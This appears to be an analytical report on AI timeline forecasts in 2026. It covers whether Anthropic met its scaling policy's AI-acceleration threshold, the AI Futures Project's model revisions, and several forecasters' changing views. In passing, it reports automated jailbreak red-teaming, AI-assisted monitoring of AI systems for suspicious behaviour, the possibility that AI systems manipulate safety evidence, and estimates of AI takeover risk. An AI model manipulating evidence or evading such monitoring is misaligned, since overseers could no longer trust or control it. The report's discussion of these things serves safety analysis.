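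### Has Anthropic met the threshold?

Cotra judged on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy requires a pace twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and she compared this with METR's estimate that the pace was about twice that of earlier years. She also relied on METR's guess that AI was the main reason for the continuing acceleration.

However, the policy's first condition is not met on METR's central figures. If the old pace of progress is 1, the current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, hiring and other factors would have raised the pace to 1.2 without it, so the current pace is only 1.67 times what Anthropic would expect without AI. With the same 80% share, a ratio of 2 would require progress at about 2.7 times the old pace. That is just inside the 95% interval from the main analysis, so the published evidence doesn't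 rule out a doubling on this stricter comparison, but a doubling is less likely than the headline figure suggests.

The second condition raises a separate problem, because METR's baseline is an average over nineteen months and the policy specifies the *fastest* extended rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, for example, the 1.9 figure falls to 1.6.

Anthropic avoided both difficulties by relying on the word "expect". In its second amendment to the prospectus, on November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the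 two statements are compatible, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company thinks its research is going.

McCandlish was more guarded in public. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

It makes sense for the threshold to let Anthropic rely on expectations. Anthropic had admitted to investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators" and that it had missed an acceleration before. If it had waited for benchmarks to confirm a doubling, the models that caused it would already have been in use for months. The pace in October was about 1.9 times the old one, so it was reasonable to expect a doubling soon.

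The determination is incomplete as a forecast, though, because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The policy does not limit how far ahead Anthropic may look, so the company could make the same determination whether it expected a doubling next month or in three years. Zinner found no announcement of the determination outside the prospectus. Companies can be liable for risks they leave out of a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose this one early that it would not have in a blog post.

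### What Anthropic has to do now

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The table that defines the threshold separates Anthropic's own plans as a company from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans include "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and publish reports on all of this for at least one independent outside expert to review.

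Anthropic had one of the planned measures ready before it declared the threshold met. It wanted its internal testers to find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, better than all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared that system with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards.

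The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this point should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing its models. This would require security roughly matching the second-highest of five levels proposed by RAND, a research organisation. The developer should also show that insiders, including its chief executive, could not misuse the models, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. It must allow for the possibility that AI systems manipulated the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that stopped alone might leave the lead to careless ones.

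The policy therefore covers the most dangerous part of the problem in its recommendations, and its binding requirements are mostly for research, monitoring and reporting. Even the roadmap goals for carrying out the company's plans are "not hard commitments", according to the policy. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

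Anthropic has since slowed some of its work, though the threshold did not require this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI and presented Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following them voluntarily. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. At twice the old pace, even a complete six-week halt would set Anthropic back by only as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks.

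In a roadmap dated October 19, three weeks before the determination, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

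## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project revised the forecasts behind its scenario *AI 2027* four times. The first revision, in December 2025, moved the group's dates later, and the other three, all in 2026, moved them earlier. METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the largest of the four. The group publishes its models, its parameter values and many of its probability distributions, so outsiders can see why its dates changed much more clearly than they can with an AI company's forecasts.

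### The scenario and the model behind it

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on April 3, 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. In the story, AI automates a leading company's coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the coding milestone was 2030, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing its next model.

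That milestone was the *superhuman coder*, an AI that could do as much as a company's whole coding staff would if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The statistical model that accompanied the scenario put the superhuman coder's arrival in December 2028, but Lifland added time for mistakes he might not have noticed.

The simpler version of that model started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland said ten years, and a colleague said six weeks. They extended the trend to that length, then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. They gave a roughly 40% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, with a median of 4.5 months per doubling, and about the same chance that growth would be "superexponential",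 with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

### Criticism of the superexponential curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist went through the model's code and objected most strongly to this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A curve that starts at 15 minutes reaches ten years of work in about 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes only eight months longer. A reader who ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

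A forecast that barely depends on what AI can do today needs strong evidence for its other assumptions. The group had given little support for the 10% figure and at first treated it as certain. The physicist also found that a graph the group had circulated did not match the model's typical output.

The authors conceded several of these points. They apologised for the graph, and Lifland's updated version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. They also dropped an argument based on companies releasing models sooner after training, because the physicist had shown that it implied slower underlying growth, not faster. But they kept the superexponential curve, reasoning that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must go to infinity.

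That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not by any particular date, and the forecast depends heavily on the timing. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried an ordinary exponential in the group's next forecasting model, keeping his other parameters the same. This delayed his date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time seen in recent AI models, about four months, gave 2030.

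### How the December 2025 model works

The new model, called the AI Futures Model, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. It runs many simulations with different parameter values to produce a spread of dates.

The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend to the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. It slows the trend if computing power or staff numbers grow more slowly, and speeds it up as AI takes over more of the research.

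In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the group's term for the judgement to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better judgement makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, whose judgement matches that of the best human researcher, so a company no longer needs human researchers. If computing power for experiments is scarce, automated coding helps less and this stage takes longer.

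In the third stage, AIs that do AI research build better ones. Their judgement improves, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If judgement improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution takes less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating even without more computing power. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median parameters in the new model, each takes 20% longer than the last if better judgement is the only thing driving progress. But the parameters are so uncertain that the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

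### Why the dates moved later

With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve, or September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger gap, about five years, by cause.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
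| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though each improvement makes the next harder to find. AI also provided large speed-ups long before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because of a bug.

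Both forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes, because doing so had worked well with the first model. His median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Kokotajlo felt strongly that the milestone could not be more than five years away, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model.

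Kokotajlo also wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued at the same pace, which he thought less likely than not, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. His later revisions are easier to judge because he set these conditions in advance.

He was less careful with some private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to account for it fully in one to three months, when he knew more, and expected this to make his dates earlier. But if he expected the new evidence to raise his probabilities on average, he should have raised them immediately.

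### What the newspapers reported

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project criticised several articles, including the *Guardian*'s report on the new model, headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old modal year with the new medians. They had also attributed the result displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's parameters. The AI Futures Project accepted that it had not made its old medians or its new mode prominent, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first.

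The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but their comparison exaggerated the change. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with the new model's December 2031 suggests a shift of almost five years, but Lifland's median for automating coding moved by about two, from 2030 to early 2032. Those two medians are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the superhuman coder and the second is for the slightly easier Automated Coder.

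### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was published 21 months before January 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events it set in January 2027 would happen around December 2027, and those it set in December 2027 would happen in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they estimated that these events would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

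The average covers very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI's speed-up of software research was far behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo now thought that AI had sped up this research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, and had reached the scenario's starting level only by the end of the year.

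One critic noted that the group itself estimated the speed-up at only 17% of the predicted level, and argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Someone on the group's side replied that AI company revenue, a better sign of practical usefulness, had since passed the level predicted in the scenario.

The faulty graph from 2025 also complicated the grading. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the old model should have produced, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had drawn. So one of the most important predictions was either on pace or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve is used.

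AI progress looks much further behind the scenario when measured on real work inside AI companies. Naam calculated that the scenario's time horizon at 80% success was 111 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data on its own research, and 114 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 111 is more than two years of progress. However, OpenAI's tasks are messier than the METR tasks on which the scenario's curve is based.

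By July the AI Futures Project had raised its preliminary estimate from 65% to about 75% because more data had come in. In August it gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the August change may reflect a new scoring method, since the group had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had been too fast. The group also acknowledged some qualitative misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026, of which there was no sign.

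### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and gave four reasons. It had switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks. It had added results for new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

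Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, its term for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

Three of the four reasons amount to one, because the new tasks and new models also made the doubling time look shorter. Kokotajlo's lower requirement was a separate judgement. Reducing it from three years to one removed 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brought his forecast forward by about six months. He based the reduction on how impressive he found Opus 4.6, which is hard for others to check. But METR's trend had kept up its pace, which was one of the conditions he had named in December.

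The requirement was also the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group therefore added two methods that don't require this number. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, the group assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially.

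Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting values, which nobody had measured well. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from METR's trial with programmers. With that starting value, the forecast would need 8.9 doublings, which would delay the date to spring 2030. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model. A 3.5-month doubling time would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five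 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

The other new method extrapolates company revenue to the level the forecasters would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group assumed five- to sevenfold annual growth from then on.

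Kokotajlo got similar dates from the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same forecasters chose the parameters for every method, and the AI Futures Project admitted that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

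| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In August, the group made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it had not made clear whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention. Some of the small changes between April and August may therefore reflect this clarification rather than a change of mind about the technology.

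The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. Lifland and colleagues published 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought even a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

### The November 2026 revision

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

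Lifland's forecast changed even more. In August he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Twelve weeks later he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the increase. The group inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the scenario, although in August the group had judged AI's effect on the speed of research to be well behind the scenario.

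The group then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
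| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data could affect several of them at once. Davidson's model assumes that AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating, which is one of the points in dispute. The straight-line method makes the fewest assumptions about automation because it only requires progress to continue at its recent pace.

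The group got its earliest date by filtering simulations. It ran the AI Futures Model as before, discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at when the rest reached the milestone. In the typical simulation that matched, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead had cited some support for that in August, when preliminary tests found that Claude Opus 5 did as well as human experts on research questions with checkable answers. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the remaining simulations reached the milestone later because they had been speeding up more gradually.

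Filtering treats 1.7 as certain, but METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase in either case, the AI-driven acceleration would range from 1.2 to 2.1. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress no more in November than the group assumed for May.

The August forecast should also have made Kokotajlo doubt METR's estimate. The forecast gave an acceleration of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24. To think such an acceleration more likely than not, he would need evidence more than 24 times as likely under it as under a smaller one. METR's estimate is too imprecise to be evidence that strong. The November revision therefore makes sense only if the group had also lost some confidence in its August model, which it said it had.

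Mowshowitz disagreed with the group and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He thought many people were making up for not having revised their forecasts months earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find.

### Where the model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their main candidates for the error was how the model treats coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also unsure whether AI was helping more with coding than expected, doing better at research, or doing something else. Davidson still thought the case for earlier dates was clear, because AI appeared to be already more useful to researchers and improving faster.

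The largest single change in the December 2025 revision reduced how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which shifted the forecast by two years. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up research a lot at that stage. The old model may have been closer on this point, but partly because of errors that the revision corrected, namely a bug and a failure to account for diminishing returns.

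### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. On November 22, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their forecasts too quickly.

One objection concerns how much AI helps individual researchers. Tadepalli had earlier shown that AI would have to make them about seven times as fast to explain an acceleration of 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula, that sevenfold speedup would make research 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Without AI, a company would need about 11 times the computing power to get the same gain. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its best AI, but Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

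OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3, and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

This is better evidence than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But GPT-5.2 is already capable, so the answers measure how much AI has improved since that model, not how much it helps in total. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher, though not by much.

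Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not rule out more compute for experiments. If AI and experiment compute each explained half of METR's 80%, AI would account for 40% of the increase, and the AI-driven acceleration would fall from 1.7 to 1.25 (2 ÷ 1.6). An acceleration of 1.25 would have been much less surprising under the August model.

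However, Tadepalli expects that Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI made its researchers more productive. In that case, some of the effect of that computing power should be credited to AI. The objection also weakens the straight-line extrapolation less, because the extrapolation depends on how fast AI has been improving, whatever the cause. The objection would matter to the extrapolation if Anthropic could not keep increasing its computing power for experiments so quickly.

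Google DeepMind's recovery is harder to fit with the group's view. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of the company. Its Gemini 4 models then caught up on many benchmarks, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads, but acknowledges that Anthropic may still have a larger lead in its unreleased models.

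The deepest disagreement is about what happens after AI automates AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often think that AI will then run short of data in other fields or struggle with tasks whose results are hard to judge. Tadepalli finds this plausible and notes that METR's report has no bearing on it. The AI Futures Project's own model is weak here, since the group described its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough". Someone could therefore accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still put the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year well below the group's 35–65%.

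## Individual forecasters who changed their dates, and some who did not

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Ajeya Cotra, Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano and the forecasting group Sentinel also came to expect very capable AI sooner. Ege Erdil, Ramez Naam and Sayash Kapoor had much the same evidence but stayed sceptical that AI would soon transform everything. Most of these forecasters gave their reasons in essays, lectures or interviews, so it is fairly clear where they disagree.

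### Cotra and the biological anchors

Cotra has the longest record. In 2020, while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, she wrote a report on when AI would become "transformative", meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because no benchmark measured progress towards that, she used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She called these comparisons anchors.

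Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, and she used this as her lowest anchor. Her highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in humanity's evolutionary ancestry, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between. These assumed that an artificial neural network would need about as much computation to run as the brain, and used experience with machine learning to guess how much training it would need.

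She then asked when a developer could afford each amount, using three factors that grow over time:

effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms.

Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. The input that turned out most wrong was the efficiency of the algorithms. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Only one study of the question existed, and it had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, but she rounded towards slower progress. Anthropic's scaling policy now treats a threefold gain each year as ordinary. From 2020 to 2026, these rates give very different gains:

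- about 5-fold, if the computation needed halves every two and a half years
- about 23-fold, if it halves every 16 months
- about 700-fold, if efficiency triples every year.

Her estimate was therefore too low by a factor of more than 100 after six years. Even the study's figure would have been too low by a factor of about 30. Her assumptions about spending and hardware were much more accurate.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She now counted AI that could automate AI research as transformative, because she thought it would soon lead to broader capabilities. Such an AI might also learn from short tasks like writing code, which would make it cheaper to train. She expected early profits to attract more investment, and she had seen models keep improving as they grew. These changes moved her date in the right direction but did not fix the forecast's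 biggest error, which was its algorithmic input.

Cotra said that most of these changes came from thinking and talking to people, not from events. One critic found it suspicious that the changes still went the same way as opinion in the field. That worry is fair, but she published them before ChatGPT came out and changed opinion much more. Part of the ten-year shift also came from her lowering the bar for what counts as transformative, so it isn't strictly a revision.

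More recently she has made one-year predictions, which are easier to score. For 2025 she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated AI companies' annual revenue, predicting $17 billion when it was about $30 billion. The table gives some of the predictions she registered in January for the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Cotra's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
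| Longest 50% time horizon | Median 24 hours; 60% chance of 15 to about 40 | 27 hours, on METR's new, harder tasks |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Median $110 billion; 60% chance of $60–300 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by July |
| AI writes a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | About 20% | Reached |
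| Near-full automation of AI research | 10% | Not reached |

After METR's February results, Cotra thought she had underestimated how fast time horizons would grow, but by November the best time horizon was close to her median forecast from January. Her clearest miss was in mathematics. She had thought AI probably couldn't write one publishable paper that year, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem.

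Cotra's 10% for near-full automation referred to a demanding test, in which the leading company fires all its technical staff and its progress slows by less than a quarter. On November 6, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, she wrote that the evidence naively pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, she argued, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Because that claim is conditional and not a median, the gap between it and her 2040 date should not be counted as a revision.

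### Patel and the lesson of mathematics

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, changed his mind faster. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, which suggests 2033 or later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He thought AI could match the best AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

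He cited METR's assessment and a report by Anthropic that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Progress in mathematics also accounted for much of his change of mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

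Patel's argument depends on AI research being like the parts of mathematics that AI does best. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI progress has been uneven but thinks this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of proved conjectures. But AI companies mostly want training methods that work, even if no one can explain why.

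He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention. If so, a system that kept combining known ideas might have found it without deep new theory.

The analogy is weakest for testing ideas. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but a company has to train models with a method to find out whether it works, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI can search through ideas well, but weaker evidence of how fast a company with limited computing power can find out which ideas are right.

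Some readers objected that AI was doing nothing so dramatic in their own jobs. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they learn poorly. He still thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, but he has revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research and how quickly the other limitations will disappear after that.

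### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano's record is easier to check because he published probabilities and said what would change them. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he gives his forecasts as a private citizen.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden take-off from 30% to 50%.

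These numbers also imply how he should have reacted if AI had failed. His probability today has to equal the average of his possible later probabilities, so if *x* is his forecast after a failure,

0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × *x* = 25, which gives *x* ≈ 23.7.

Losing the bet should have moved Christiano's estimate by 15 percentage points, and winning it should have moved the estimate by little more than one. AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one "bit" of credit under their agreed scoring. Christiano thought this was modest evidence about whose view of AI was better.

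In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel he saw a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. He called the numbers "pretty made up". AI was improving too quickly for him to name anything it would be unable to do, but he saw no trend in useful work that he could extrapolate, and he expected companies to take a long time to fit even very capable systems into real jobs.

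By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried. In a second interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto a few days earlier, he had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

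Christiano's capability forecast has changed less than these statements suggest. In 2023 he thought that a Dyson sphere by 2030 would require roughly human-level AI within three or four years, meaning by late 2026 or 2027. His 15% chance of a Dyson sphere therefore implied at least a 15% chance of human-level AI by then. He now gives about a 33% chance of superintelligence by late 2027, which is at most about double for a similar date. The comparison is imperfect because superintelligence is a harder milestone, which makes the real change larger, and the new forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, which makes it smaller.

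Christiano mentions two triggers, METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argued in Toronto that mathematical advances in October had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but thinks it also attracts much more money and attention (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

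In 2023, Christiano told Patel that once AI was doing real jobs there would be a trend to extrapolate, but that by then people might be only a year or two "from the end of days". METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is close to the sort of evidence he was waiting for, and it did arrive late. His view of the dangers has hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

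### Sentinel, and how forecasters influence each other

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Two weeks after METR published its assessment, Croxton (2026) reported the change in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article about AI speeding up research. METR's finding therefore probably prompted the change.

Many of the people who revised their forecasts in November had been helping each other, so their conclusions were not fully independent. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers, and Greenblatt for help with the modelling. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his own forecast when he heard Christiano's interview with Patel. He wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy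 short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview added "further fuel".

Häggström's revision adds little to Christiano's as evidence about AI, and a reader who counted each of these people as an independent source would end up too confident. It is still sensible to learn from well-informed people, and a colleague's comments can catch mistakes.

### Erdil's two kinds of future

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In spring 2025 he told Patel that he expected AI able to replace a remote worker around 2045, so he has also changed his forecast. He still expects most of the change after 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo tried to find out why they disagree.

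Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI researchers have a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Better AIs use these resources more efficiently to build still better AIs, eventually producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

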